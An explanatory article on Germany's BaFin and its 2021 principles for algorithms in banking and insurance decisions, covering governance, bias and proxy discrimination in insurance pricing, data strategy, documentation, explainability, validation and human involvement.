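# BaFin's 2021 principles for the use of algorithms in decision-making processes

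## How BaFin came to write the principles, 2018 to June 2021

BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, published the 16-page paper *Big data and artificial intelligence*, subtitled "Principles for the use of algorithms in decision-making processes", on 15 June 2021. In it, BaFin describes how banks, insurers and asset managers should build, check and use algorithms that make or prepare business decisions. The paper is guidance, not law. It followed three years of study and consultation on big data and artificial intelligence (BDAI).

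BaFin, the Federal Financial Supervisory Authority, was formed on 1 May 2002, when Germany merged its separate offices for banking, securities trading and insurance. According to BaFin's *Functions & history*, its staff in Bonn and Frankfurt supervise banks, payment institutions, insurers, pension funds, asset managers and investment funds. They oversee these firms' solvency, market conduct and collective consumer protection. No bank or insurer may do business in Germany without authorisation, and BaFin has wide powers to investigate and intervene. The range of firms it supervises helps to explain why the 2021 principles are so general, because the same text has to apply to a motor insurer's pricing and a fund manager's share-picking model.

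### The 2018 report and the answers to it

In June 2018 BaFin published a long report on how big data and artificial intelligence (BDAI) might affect the financial sector, *Big Data trifft auf künstliche Intelligenz* ("Big data meets artificial intelligence"). Two consultancies, Partnerschaft Deutschland and the Boston Consulting Group, worked on the report, along with a Fraunhofer research institute for data analysis. A month later BaFin opened a consultation on the report with a notice, *Big Data und Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

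BaFin called the report speculative and warned that its legal assessments did not describe administrative practice. Much of the chapter on supervision consists of questions, such as whether BaFin should look at what an algorithm produces in a test scenario as well as at the paperwork, and whether risky applications need the kind of backup found in aviation, where several independent systems measure an aircraft's speed. At a press conference that May, Raimund Röseler, then head of banking supervision, had asked what happens to banks' "four-eyes principle", under which two people check a transaction, when no human looks at individual deals.

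BaFin already insisted that senior management stays responsible for automated processes and that a firm may not excuse itself by calling its model a black box. The second point rested on the Fraunhofer researchers' distinction between transparency, which means understanding the behaviour of a whole system, and explainability, which means identifying the main factors behind one particular decision. Transparency is often impossible with a complex model, and BaFin set the easier standard of explainability.

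The consultation drew 31 responses from associations, individual firms, authorities and academics. BaFin's *Big data meets artificial intelligence* (2019), the English summary published that March, gives every response the same weight, whether it came from a single company or an association speaking for a whole industry, so "most respondents" is a rough measure of opinion.

Most of them found the existing rules adequate. They regarded a BDAI application as one more change of process and wanted BaFin to issue guidelines on how the existing provisions applied to it. Others expected that the rules would need revising in the medium term. They doubted, for instance, whether current regulation properly covered the validation of BDAI algorithms, the checks on whether a model is accurate and suitable for its use. One suggestion was that firms appoint algorithm officers, comparable to data protection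 officers.

Respondents disagreed about explainability. Some thought it was in firms' own interest and suggested ways to achieve it, such as running the old and new models in parallel or approximating a complex model with a simple one. Others said that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, was very hard to explain, and that supervisors should look at forecast quality and stability instead. They also opposed any approval procedure for BDAI applications, saying it would slow innovation and disadvantage them against unregulated technology companies. Felix Hufeld, BaFin's president, told readers not to expect supervisors "to shoot from the hip". He wanted the industry to develop best practices first, after which BaFin would consider which of them to turn into standards.

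In a December 2018 article, *Supervision and Regulation in the Age of Big Data and Artificial Intelligence*, BaFin had also raised the possibility of firmer rules. It asked whether "Minimum Requirements for Algorithms" would soon follow, modelled on MaRisk, its circular on banks' risk management, but immediately added that more regulation was not the main objective. The 2021 principles were closer to the interpretation guidelines that most respondents had requested.

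### Why BaFin does not approve algorithms

Even so, BaFin (2020) reported in an April article that consumer protection experts, politicians and industry representatives had for some time been urging it to approve algorithms in advance. Approval would appeal to a firm that buys its software from an outside provider because it would assure the firm that the product is lawful. The industry was evidently divided, given what some firms had said in the consultation.

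BaFin declined to introduce general approval of algorithms because no statute provides a basis for it. It also argued that a large-scale review would tie up staff it prefers to assign to areas of risk, and that for most algorithms the effort would hardly be worthwhile. Approval would also, in its view, hold a process run by software to a stricter standard than the same process run by people.

BaFin's strongest argument against approving algorithms on their own is that an algorithm's results depend on the data, and one that suits one context may give unusable results in another. If BaFin had approved a model for forecasting defaults on car loans, for example, a bank that used it to judge small businesses could make bad loans with an approved algorithm. BaFin therefore supervises the whole algorithm-based decision-making process, from the data source through the algorithm to the business decision.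 The 2021 principles keep this position almost unchanged. BaFin examines such processes and objects to them where the risk warrants it, whether it is licensing a firm, supervising it from year to year or pursuing a breach of the law.

Statute makes some exceptions. The most important are for internal models, which banks and insurers build to calculate how much capital they must hold. European law also requires approval for the models that central counterparties, the clearing houses between buyers and sellers, use to set margin requirements. BaFin's reason is that these models affect the resilience of the firm and potentially the stability of the financial system. Even for these models, BaFin judges whether a model suits its purpose, looking at its method, its validation and its calibration (how its parameters are set from data). The exception mattered little for machine learning at first,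 since respondents to the 2018 consultation reported that firms did not yet use BDAI in models needing approval.

### Three features in place of a definition

BaFin defines artificial intelligence as the combination of big data, computing resources and machine learning. In machine learning a computer learns from data, whereas in a rules-based process a programmer decides which results follow from which inputs. BaFin concedes that this definition cannot separate AI from conventional statistics. For example, banks have long used logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates the probability of default from a weighted sum of a customer's characteristics. A computer works out the weights from past loans, so this method also learns from data. There is no particular point at which adding more records and characteristics turns it into AI.

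BaFin therefore wrote for algorithms in general and aimed its principles at those with considerable complexity, short recalibration cycles and a high level of automation. An invented example shows why each feature raises risk. Bank A uses a scorecard for consumer loans that gives applicants 20 points for a steady job, 15 for a clean payment record and so on, and it lends to anyone who reaches 60. Staff set the points in January, a second team tests them on past loans, and the points stay fixed until the next yearly review. Bank B uses a neural network with several hundred inputs, retrains it every night and lets it decide 2,000 applications a day without anyone monitoring it.

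When Bank A rejects a customer with 55 points, anyone can add up the scorecard and see why the customer fell five points short. Bank B's model combines thousands of weights to reach a decision. Neither the bank's staff nor an inspector can retrace that calculation by hand, so a mistake in the model can go unnoticed.

Retraining makes the checking harder still. Bank A uses the same scorecard that the second team tested, but if a validation at Bank B takes three weeks, the bank has replaced the model 21 times before the validators report. BaFin is referring to this problem when it writes that the boundaries between calibration and validation blur.

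Automation then multiplies the effect of any error. BaFin's *Big data and artificial intelligence* (2021), the announcement that accompanied the paper and shares its title, describes the danger as one of scale, because processes grow more easily and each algorithm has a larger effect. If Bank B's network wrongly rejects one applicant in twenty, it turns away 100 people a day and 2,100 in the three weeks of the validation, far more than a careless loan officer could in the same time.

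The scorecard has a weakness too, because it becomes less accurate when economic conditions change. Frequent retraining is partly a remedy for this, and BaFin does not forbid it. In a later topic page, *Big data, artificial intelligence and machine learning*, BaFin asks firms to justify rapid retraining and to balance fresh data against the need to explain and validate the model.

The three features have clear advantages over a legal definition of AI. A firm cannot escape them by relabelling its neural network as statistics, and they will not date as quickly as a list of techniques would. They also relate directly to the reason for concern. But they are vague, because BaFin gives no measure of how complex or how automated an algorithm has to be, and does not say whether one feature is enough. Bank A's scorecard would have one of the three, automation, if it decided thousands of loans unattended.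 A neural network that staff retrain once a year and consult only as a second opinion would also have one, complexity.

The principles apply "primarily" to algorithms with all three features, so they could still cover both of these cases. The law firm DLA Piper drew a sharper boundary in *German financial regulator BaFin issues principles on big data and artificial intelligence* (2021), writing that the features "differentiate" such algorithms from "mere statistical IT applications", a line BaFin had said it could not draw. On its later topic page, BaFin explains that the intensity of an inspection depends on which characteristics a method has and how pronounced they are, which favours the looser reading. Such a sliding scale works tolerably well in guidance but would cause trouble in a statute, because a firm that faces a fine needs to know beforehand whether the rule covers its model.

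### Guidance beside binding law

BaFin calls the principles "preliminary ideas for minimum supervisory requirements" and a basis for discussion, but says firms can already use them as guidance. Any stricter rules or administrative practices take precedence, and following the principles does not exempt a firm from them. *Putting the human in the loop*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields, describes the paper as non-binding guidelines.

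BaFin words the principles more strongly than their status suggests. Four address the whole firm and ten address the development and application of an algorithm, and many of them use the word "must". For example, senior management must have sufficient technical expertise. BaFin says that many of the principles are not completely new, but it seldom marks which ones restate an existing duty and which go further, so compliance officers have to work that out themselves.

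BaFin's general rule is "same business, same risk, same rules". A bank that lends to consumers owes the same care whether a loan officer, a scorecard or a neural network makes the decision. Lawyers call such a rule technology-neutral. BaFin also applies the principle of proportionality, scaling its demands to the risk and complexity of what it supervises. It would demand far more of a model that steers a bank's liquidity than of a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours.

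BaFin has written fourteen principles for algorithms and none for loan officers, so it is fair to question how neutral it remains. In 2020 it had warned against holding algorithms to needlessly strict standards. In 2021 it argued that closer supervision is justified where an algorithm adds risks, above all the risk that one error is repeated across many decisions. On that view, the duty is unchanged but takes more work to fulfil. This argument holds for Bank B but is weaker for a simple algorithm that replaces a single clerk, where the firm has to rely on BaFin's sense of proportion.

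BaFin's 2021 principles are not binding, but they can still matter a good deal in an inspection. Suppose BaFin examines Bank B and finds no record of who validated the lending model, or when. It cannot accuse the bank of breaching the principles, but it can use section 25a of the German Banking Act, which requires every institution to have a proper business organisation and makes the management board responsible for it. The section is broad and does not mention algorithms, but BaFin had already written in December 2018 that a model nobody can trace or verify potentially points to a dysfunctional organisation.

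Bank B can learn in advance from the principles what BaFin is likely to regard as proper when an algorithm is used in a decision. It can still argue that its own arrangements satisfy section 25a, but it will have to explain why they differ from the principles. A bank that followed the principles can show that it worked to known expectations, though this protects it less than an approval would.

### The aim beyond Germany

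BaFin also wrote for other rule-makers. In its 2020 Digital Finance Strategy, the European Commission had announced that it would work with the three European supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, to clarify by 2024 at the latest whether and how existing financial regulation should apply to BDAI. BaFin meant its paper to make a "significant contribution" to this work and to that of global standard-setters such as the Financial Stability Board and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. It also expected committees at DIN and ISO, the German and international standards bodies, to produce further technical standards, and offered to support them.

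In the announcement, BaFin called the principles only a milestone and said that a discussion paper on machine learning in risk models, written jointly with the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, would follow by mid-July. The European plans probably help to explain the principles' tentative legal form. EU rules were likely to supersede any binding German rules within a few years, but preliminary ideas could still influence what the Commission and the European authorities decided.

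## June 2021: the four principles for the whole firm

BaFin begins with four key principles for the whole firm, which apply both when the firm builds an algorithm and when it uses one. They cover management responsibility, risk and outsourcing, bias, and differentiation that the law prohibits. They take up little more than two pages, so firms have to look to statute and scholarship for much of the detail.

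### Management responsibility

Senior management must set the firm's strategy and rules for algorithm-based decision-making processes and clearly list the potential, limits and risks of these processes. As in 2018, BaFin holds senior management responsible for all significant business decisions, including those based on an algorithm.

For this reason BaFin wants sufficient technical expertise in senior management. It had already made joining boards easier for IT specialists in 2017, and *IT competency among management board members* (2018) explains the terms. A candidate with extensive knowledge of IT may now need only six months' practical experience of banking or insurance. But the board is still collectively responsible, and each member must step in at the first sign of trouble in a colleague's area. BaFin therefore more readily accepts an IT specialist on a board of more than three people,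 where the others know the core business well.

Mutual oversight also requires the head of lending to notice when something goes wrong in the IT board member's area, but BaFin sets no minimum level of IT knowledge for that role. Pohlmann, Vossen and colleagues (2022) suggest a sensible standard in *Künstliche Intelligenz, Bias und Versicherungen*, a legal and technical analysis of AI bias in insurance. Board members must understand their company's business model, so if the company sells products that use AI, they must know the discrimination risks, though they do not necessarily need IT training.

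Reports must also suit their readers, from the modeller up to the board. A modeller can use a table of error rates for a hundred customer segments, but a board member needs to know that the model wrongly rejects one applicant in twenty, and what that costs. BaFin also wants people with technical knowledge in the independent control functions, such as compliance and internal audit. Pohlmann and colleagues go further, arguing that in mass business a compliance officer may need AI to detect discrimination by an AI system, and that proper governance would then oblige the insurer to use AI for this.

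### Risk management and the telematics case

Under the principle on risk and outsourcing, a firm should analyse how likely wrong decisions are and how much damage they could do, document the result, and apply safeguards where the risk originates. Suppose a motor insurer's app overstates speed on one phone model. If 5,000 customers each lose a €60 annual discount as a result, the error costs them €300,000 a year. The insurer can use that estimate to justify testing the app on every common phone before launch.

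BaFin also recommends a single framework for all of a firm's algorithms and their interdependencies. If a pricing model uses the output of a fraud model, for instance, an error in the fraud model also distorts prices, and a team that checks only the pricing model may not find the cause.

When a firm uses a service provider's application, senior management must clearly define who is responsible, who reports and who monitors. According to Pohlmann and colleagues, an insurer that outsources a function remains responsible under the Insurance Supervision Act for meeting every supervisory requirement. It must pass its requirements on bias down to the provider and secure the supervisor's access to the provider by contract.

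BaFin also asks firms to adapt their cyber security, because algorithms that depend on mass data are vulnerable to poisoning attacks, in which someone subtly changes the input data. Fraudsters might send a motor insurer thousands of invented trips in which fast driving at night never leads to a claim. Each record would look ordinary, but a model retrained on them would learn to give fast night drivers a discount. The attackers could send the data through the normal channel without breaking into the insurer's computers.

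BaFin illustrates this principle with a telematics tariff, which certain groups of motor insurance customers can choose. The insurer continuously collects driving data such as speed and GPS location, uses AI to form a risk profile from them, and adds a surcharge or discount to the basic rate. It must keep the data interfaces secure and working properly, protect the data against manipulation, and take into account the outside companies that often help to store data in the cloud. It must also restrict access to personal data and prepare for a breakdown. If data stop arriving in real time, the insurer can use another recording system or give customers a general discount until the fault is repaired.

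Data protection can lead insurers to outsource the processing of driving data. An insurer that held both the driving data and the customer's name could trace that person's movements. According to Pohlmann and colleagues, the data protection commissioner of North Rhine-Westphalia therefore recommended keeping the two sets of data apart, and insurers usually do so by having a subsidiary process the driving data. The insurer then has one more company to control.

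BaFin does not discuss discrimination in the telematics case, although GPS data make it an obvious concern. The data show where a car is parked overnight, and a person's neighbourhood can be a clue to ethnic origin. An insurer could do everything BaFin describes in the case and still charge one ethnic group more than another for the same driving.

### Preventing bias

BaFin wants firms to prevent bias, the systematic distortion of results, because relying on distorted results leads to poor business decisions and may lead firms to discriminate systematically against groups of customers, which also endangers the firms' reputation. Bias can arise at any point from development to use. BaFin's examples are poor or insufficient data, characteristics that a firm excludes or overweights without good reason, and correct results that people systematically misinterpret.

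Too little data about a group can harm its members. bank und markt's *Künstliche Intelligenz kann diskriminieren* (2021), a trade journal article on research at the Leibniz Institute SAFE, gives the example of a bank with too few women in its lending data. A model trained on these data judges women's creditworthiness less accurately and may underestimate how likely they are to repay. The researchers used data from an experiment with more than 3,600 people between 2016 and 2019. The article does not report the size of the effect, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than for the amount of harm.

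Large amounts of data can also mislead. The Deutsche Aktuarvereinigung's *Vermeidung von Bias und Diskriminierung im Bereich Data Science* (2025), written by a committee of actuaries, gives examples from insurance. Applicants for life insurance may understate their weight to avoid a surcharge. An insurer may also misprice accident cover if it relies solely on data from occupational disability insurance, because it assesses applicants for the two products quite differently.

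Misinterpretation of a model's output is easy to overlook because no test of the model will detect it. Suppose a fraud model correctly flags a group of claims in which one in ten is fraudulent. If staff treat every flag as proof of fraud, they will reject nine honest claims for every fraudulent one, even though the model's output is correct.

BaFin's wording varies on how far firms must go to prevent bias. It first says it is essential that there are no biased results, then asks firms to eliminate the risk "or at least mitigate" it. *Regulation of the use of big data and AI by insurance undertakings*, a comment by the law firm Taylor Wessing, finds BaFin vague on this point and adds that tracing where bias occurs can be quite difficult in practice.

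The weaker wording is the realistic one. Pohlmann and colleagues describe three points at which developers can intervene, and conclude that no method removes bias completely:

- They can alter the training data before the model learns from them. In one method a factor between 0 and 1 determines how far the data of two groups move together, from no change to full overlap. This works with any classification algorithm but can make results harder to explain.
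- They can change the model's objective so that unequal treatment counts as a cost. This lets them trade accuracy against fairness directly, but makes the algorithm more complex.
- They can correct the results afterwards, which is comparatively simple but typically works less well.

Pohlmann and colleagues conclude that an insurer is negligent and owes compensation for foreseeable damage if it uses self-learning AI with customers and discriminates as a result. They reason that the insurer knows such AI will always carry some bias and could avoid the harm by not using it with customers. They concede that this looks hostile to innovation, but reply that insurers can still use AI if they include the liability in their calculations.

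One can object that employees are biased too, and nobody calls it negligent to hire them. Like BaFin, Pohlmann and colleagues point out that an algorithm's errors have a larger scale. That scale justifies closer checks, but it hardly shows that a firm was careless if it took every available precaution.

### Accurate but unlawful

An unbiased model can still be unlawful. Bias is a gap between a model's results and reality, whereas discrimination law forbids firms to act on certain differences even when they are real. For example, an insurer that charges men more for term life cover prices the risk accurately, because women live longer on average, but it still breaks the law.

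The ban comes from a 2004 EU directive on equal treatment of men and women in access to goods and services. The directive let member states exempt insurers where reliable data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk, but the Court of Justice declared this exemption invalid in its *Test-Achats* judgment of 1 March 2011. Since 21 December 2012, insurers may not let a customer's sex affect individual premiums or benefits in new contracts. The Deutsche Aktuarvereinigung committee notes that the rule itself biases prices. In term life insurance, men now pay systematically too little and women too much.

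Section 19 of Germany's General Equal Treatment Act (AGG) prohibits discrimination in private insurance on grounds of race, ethnic origin, sex, religion, disability, age or sexual identity. Section 20 permits insurers to differentiate by religion, disability, age or sexual identity if recognised actuarial principles support it. Insurers may therefore charge an older customer more for life insurance, but they may not add a surcharge for ethnic origin, even if actuarial data support one. Under section 18 of the Genetic Diagnostics Act, insurers generally may not request or use the results of genetic tests. BaFin names neither statute and says only that the law bars the use of certain characteristics for certain financial services.

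In an example from Pohlmann and colleagues, an AI system that makes offers to customers learns from several thousand contracts that men accept higher premiums than women, and starts quoting men more for identical risks. The system's estimate of their willingness to pay is correct, but the insurer has violated the AGG, even if unintentionally. If a customer can prove facts that suggest discrimination, the insurer must show that sex did not cause the difference. An insurer that cannot explain its model may be unable to do so.

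### Proxies

BaFin warns that a firm can still discriminate if it replaces a forbidden characteristic with an approximation, or proxy. The Deutsche Aktuarvereinigung committee imagines an insurer that sets premiums for occupational disability cover by shoe size. Men would pay more because they have larger feet on average and a higher risk of disability, even though large feet do not cause disability.

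A model can use a proxy without anyone having chosen it. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) explains that complex models often infer protected information implicitly while being fitted to data. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) likewise describes models that effectively reconstruct the forbidden attribute from neutral ones.

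If insurers couldn't use any characteristic that correlates with sex, they would have very little to base prices on. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) therefore allow correlated factors that are "true risk factors in their own right". A motor insurer may use engine size even if men drive more powerful cars, but not the driver's height or weight.

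This distinction is harder to apply when a factor predicts claims and nobody is sure why. According to *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025), regulators in Washington State have moved to restrict or ban credit-based insurance scores because the scores may act as proxies for race and socioeconomic status.

A pricing model can charge women and men different average prices without using sex as an input, if another input acts as a proxy for it. In a hypothetical example, an insurer covers equal numbers of women and men. Claims cost €400 a year for each woman and €600 for each man, whatever car they drive, and 80% of women but only 20% of men drive small cars. The insurer sets prices by car size alone. Women make up 80% of small-car drivers, so the price for a small car is 0.8 × €400 + 0.2 × €600 = €440. For large cars the proportions are reversed and the price is €560. Women then pay €464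 on average and men €536.

The insurer can detect the proxy by comparing claims within each sex. Claims cost €400 for women and €600 for men, whether the car is small or large. Car size therefore makes no difference to the risk, yet a large car costs €120 more to insure, entirely because most drivers of large cars are men.

Suppose instead that the car determines the risk, and that anyone in a small car costs €400 and anyone in a large car costs €600. The table compares the two situations.

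| | Car is only a proxy | Car is a true risk factor |
|---|---|---|
| Women's claims, small / large car | €400 / €400 | €400 / €600 |
| Men's claims, small / large car | €600 / €600 | €400 / €600 |
| Price, small / large car | €440 / €560 | €400 / €600 |
| Average price, women / men | €464 / €536 | €440 / €560 |

The gap in average price between the sexes is larger when the car is a true risk factor (€120 instead of €72), but the Commission's guidelines would allow that tariff. An insurer that compared only average prices would therefore worry more about the tariff that is allowed than about the other one.

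Actuaries have a formal remedy, the "discrimination-free price". *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) contrasts it with an "unawareness price", which merely omits the protected characteristic. In the illustration, the unawareness price weights the costs of women and men by their shares among drivers of the same car, so it still indirectly reflects sex. The discrimination-free price uses the same weights for every car, normally the shares among all customers. With equal numbers of women and men, insurance for either car would then cost €500.

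Both the check and the remedy require the insurer to know each customer's sex. The European Commission allows insurers to collect and use this information, for example to monitor their portfolios, as long as it does not alter individual premiums. Ethnic origin is more difficult, because financial firms often do not record it and data protection law restricts its use. Pohlmann and colleagues cite researchers who inferred ethnicity from addresses and first names to test algorithms for fairness.

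### Evidence from insurance and credit

The most detailed recent evidence on prices comes from the United States. In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) analysed premiums quoted by 34 car insurers in Illinois. After controlling for risk and geography, they found that people in minority zip codes paid between $34 and $158 more a year than people in white zip codes. The difference appeared at all 34 insurers.

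They also tested for proxies. An auditor fits one regression of prices on the permitted factors and another that adds ethnicity, then measures how much the weight of a permitted factor changes. A large change suggests that the factor was standing in for ethnicity. The usual formula overstates the uncertainty in this change because it treats the two regressions as independent, although both use the same prices. Huang and Hooker flagged none of the insurers with that formula. When they corrected it, they found a statistically significant change at all 34, and at 16 the change also exceeded their threshold for size.

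These data describe zip codes, not individual drivers, and Huang and Hooker present the results as an illustration of their method, not a definitive audit of any insurer. The gap between none and 16 still matters to a German firm that has to choose its own test, because a tariff may pass under an established formula but fail under a better one.

The European evidence is more limited. Pohlmann and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in England in which a motor insurance comparison site quoted higher premiums to men with names such as Muhammad Khan than to men with traditional English names and identical risk profiles.

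The findings on credit are more mixed. Huang and Hooker summarise a 2021 study by Fu and colleagues, who found racial and gender bias in peer-to-peer lending algorithms that did not use protected attributes. But in a study of microloans, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that algorithms trained on human decisions partly reduced the human evaluators' bias, even without a fairness rule. Removing the bias from the training data improved the results further. A bank that replaced its algorithm with human evaluators for fear of bias might therefore treat its customers less fairly.

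### No prescribed test

BaFin asks firms to establish "(statistical) verification processes" to rule out discrimination, but does not prescribe a test or specify the largest gap it would accept. This is reasonable because researchers have defined fairness in several ways, and Huang and Hooker note that no system can satisfy several of the main definitions at once unless the groups have equal underlying rates. For example, the tariff with the proxy fails a comparison of average prices but passes a comparison of women and men with the same car, who pay the same price. German law also treats age differently from sex, so one test could not serve for both.

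Prescribed tests can also have side effects. Huang and Hooker cite research in which firms that expected to have to equalise outcomes invested less in model accuracy where better models would have mattered most. In *AI at banks and insurers* (2024), BaFin staff members Albers, Fahrenwaldt and colleagues also consider fairness metrics alone unsuitable for ensuring non-discrimination.

Pohlmann and colleagues think it matters more that a firm uses a suitable fairness metric than which one it uses. They cite a comparison in which different definitions of fairness led to similar results. That may often be true in practice, but the two tariffs in the table show that a firm cannot count on it.

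The case against BaFin's silence is that a firm can choose a small sample, or try several tests and report the one it passes. Huang and Hooker point out that finding no statistically significant difference does not prove fairness, because a small sample can miss a serious gap, while a very large one makes even a trivial gap significant. They propose a method from drug regulation, under which the firm must show that the gap lies within a tolerance fixed in advance. The possible verdicts are pass, fail and insufficient information.

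BaFin was right not to impose one fairness test on every bank, insurer and fund manager. But it could have asked each firm to choose its test and tolerance before seeing the results and to record its reasons. That would not have required agreement on the best definition of fairness. BaFin's president had wanted the industry to develop best practices first, but it has been slow to do so for fairness. Almost four years after the principles appeared, the Deutsche Aktuarvereinigung committee reported that insurers still had no uniform approach to fairness metrics.

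## June 2021: the principles for building and using an algorithm

BaFin's other ten principles cover the process from planning an algorithm to using it daily. BaFin splits this process into two phases, but calls the split very simplified. Six principles cover the development phase, when a firm selects, calibrates and validates the algorithm. The other four cover the application phase, when the firm interprets the results and uses them in decisions, either automatically or with the help of experts. The phases overlap because BaFin expects firms to correct the model when they find problems in use.

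### Data

Three of the six development principles concern data. Under the first, a firm needs a data strategy, which BaFin describes as a verifiable process that guarantees a continuous supply of data and sets standards for their quality and quantity. The firm must put the strategy into practice through data governance with clear responsibilities. For example, a lending model might use monthly income, but some branches might enter annual income for self-employed customers. If one named person is responsible for that field, the bank is more likely to notice the error before it trains the model on incomes that are twelve times too high.

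The firm must also consider data protection as early as the planning stage, including its duty to inform the people whose data it uses. Removing names is often not enough to protect people's identities. In its 2018 report, BaFin cited research showing that postcode, sex and date of birth together identify 87% of people in the United States. One remedy is k-anonymity, which means preparing the data so that no query matches fewer than k records. With k set at 10, a bank might have to replace dates of birth with age bands, which could make its model less accurate. The bank would do better to discover this before building the model.

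The data for calibration and validation must be relevant to the application and represent all relevant subgroups. BaFin wants firms to guard against bias starting with data preparation, for instance when they aggregate data. A bank that merges all self-employed applicants into one category cannot check later whether its model works for farmers.

For highly risk-sensitive decisions, a firm should store the data themselves. For others, it should at least document how it selected the data and how they are structured, for example with statistics on their distribution. An auditor can use stored data to retrain the model and look for the records that caused a fault. This is not possible with only a summary showing, for example, that 3% of the borrowers were under 25. BankingHub's *BaFin’s regulatory requirements for AI applications*, a commentary from the consultancy zeb, considers storage essential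 for finding and removing data that led to bias.

BaFin does not say where high risk begins or how to reconcile data storage with data protection law, which limits how long firms may keep personal data. A bank that uses a lending model for eight years needs a legal ground for keeping former customers' records that long. Otherwise it has to anonymise them and accept that a retrained model may differ from the original.

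### Reproducible results and documentation

BaFin describes accurate and robust results as the ultimate objective. Results should also be reproducible, so that an independent third party can repeat a test later and get the same answer. BaFin expects reproducibility to make results understandable and verifiable "at least to a certain degree", and to make firms more careful in choosing and calibrating a model.

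That qualification is necessary because a bank can save a neural network, enter the same loan application a year later and get the same default probability without anyone knowing how the network arrived at it. Large language models are harder to reproduce. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, a paper on how financial regulators can deal with explainability, point out that such a model picks each word partly at random, so the same input can produce different outputs. A firm that used one to summarise loan files would have to save every summary or control the random choices.

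Under the documentation principle, a firm documents how it selects, calibrates and validates its model. For selection, it records whether the model suits the application, how well the model performs statistically, and how complex, interpretable and auditable the model is. For calibration, it records how it chose the training data and why it chose particular tuning parameters, which are settings that developers fix themselves, such as the number of decision trees. It then describes the validation. BaFin concedes that these steps can overlap, because a firm has to compare several models to select one and often learns how good a model is only after calibrating and validating it.

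A firm that chooses a complex model must give its reasons and weigh the better predictions against the added complexity. In an invented example, a bank tests a scorecard and a neural network on 1,000 past borrowers who defaulted. The scorecard would have caught 700 and the network 740, with the same number of good customers rejected. At a loss of €5,000 per default, the network would have saved €200,000 more than the scorecard, which the bank can compare with the cost of validating and monitoring it. If the network had caught only 705, the extra saving would have been €25,000 and the choice much harder to defend. In 2018 BaFin had suggested a general discussion of how much complexity a given improvement justifies in models that need approval, but the 2021 principles leave each firm to decide.

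BaFin illustrates documentation with the example of a bank that has an established process for rating companies, based on figures such as those in their accounts. The bank adds a second process that searches annual reports for keywords and draws conclusions about creditworthiness using a random forest, a method that combines many randomly generated decision trees. The bank then merges the two results. If they differ significantly, a credit analyst compares the machine's result with an independent expert assessment and makes the final decision. The analyst therefore needs to know which keywords the process used and how they affected the rating, and the bank must document the training results in a form the analyst can use.

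Such a record may not be enough for the analyst, who has to judge a particular company. It can show that the word "restructuring" usually lowers a rating, but in a random forest the effect of one word can depend on the others, so "restructuring" may have counted for little in that company's rating.

### Explainability without a principle of its own

The fourteen principles cover explainability through several duties, though no principle is named after it. A firm must document its model, make the results reproducible, justify the model's complexity and give human reviewers the insight they need. Explainability had been one of BaFin's firmest demands in 2018, when the regulator expected firms to be able to identify the main factors behind an individual decision. In an interview BaFin published that July, its president, Felix Hufeld, said it must be possible "at all times" to track how an automated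 process reaches a decision.

This is a common approach. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidelines on model risk from five countries and found that only a couple explicitly mention explainability. In the others it is implicit in the rules on governance, documentation, validation and monitoring.

The 2021 principles allow a bank to use a neural network for lending if it justifies the choice, documents the calibration, arranges independent validation and can reproduce the results. BankingHub argues that neural networks can hardly meet the traceability requirement and that BaFin thereby limits how complex a bank's AI can be. This overstates the restriction, since BaFin would not ask firms to justify complex models if it meant to exclude them.

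It is less clear whether good documentation can make up for a missing explanation. Bank B, the invented lender with the neural network, may be able to show that its forecasts have been accurate for three years but not why it rejected a particular baker. It has a reasonable defence under the 2021 principles, but it fails by the standard of 2018. BaFin had also asked in 2018 how to establish a minimum standard of explainability, possibly graded by area of use, but the 2021 principles do not set one. BaFin later added an explainability requirement to MaRisk.

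Bank B could try to explain the rejection afterwards. LIME, a method BaFin named in 2018, makes many slightly altered copies of the baker's data, runs them through the network and fits a simple model to the results. If debt has the most weight in the simple model, the bank can give debt as the main reason. Another method looks for the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, such as 15% less debt.

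According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, explanations of this kind can be inaccurate, can change drastically when the data changes slightly, and can mislead while sounding plausible. There is no generally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct. In 2018, BaFin was too confident that such explanations would be true. The 2021 principles do not specify which methods are acceptable or how a firm should test them.

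Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would let firms use complex models with limited explainability if they perform better and the firm has adequate safeguards. The 2021 principles leave room for this, but they offer the baker little, because the documentation BaFin wants is for the firm, its auditors and its supervisors. Respondents to the 2018 consultation had told BaFin that reasons are particularly important to customers, who need them to correct inaccurate data. The baker has to rely mainly on data protection law to get those reasons.

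### Validation

BaFin wants every algorithm validated before a firm uses it. A person or function that took no part in the modelling should carry out the first validation or at least examine it. The firm must also set and document the intervals for later validations and define the events that require an extra one. BaFin's examples are a systematic change in the input data, an economic shock, a change in the law and a warning from the algorithm's daily use. If a lending model was trained on years of 1% interest rates and rates rise to 4% in March, the bank should validate the model again before the annual validation in November.

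In December 2018, BaFin suggested that firms try out self-learning algorithms in a test environment and then run them alongside the existing system before going live. The 2021 principles do not require this, but running both systems in parallel would give validators real cases on which to compare the old and new decisions.

Independent validation is difficult when a firm buys its model, because the supplier may refuse to reveal how it works, and BaFin's validation principle does not address this problem. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 British survey in which half the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. For such models, American guidelines let banks rely more on benchmarking and on sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs and observing the outputs. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a third-party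 model unfit for purpose if the firm does not fully understand it.

If Bank B retrains its network every night, it has to decide whether each version is a new model that needs its own initial validation. BaFin later acknowledged that there is no clear distinction between maintaining a model and changing it, but called such a distinction indispensable for supervision.

### Why signing off is not enough

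The first application principle is "putting the human in the loop". Employees should be sufficiently involved in interpreting and using an algorithm's results, and more so where a process is critical to the business or carries greater risk. BaFin says their involvement should bring real benefits and not consist merely of approving every decision. For critical processes, it also recommends a period in which people can still intervene and reverse a decision.

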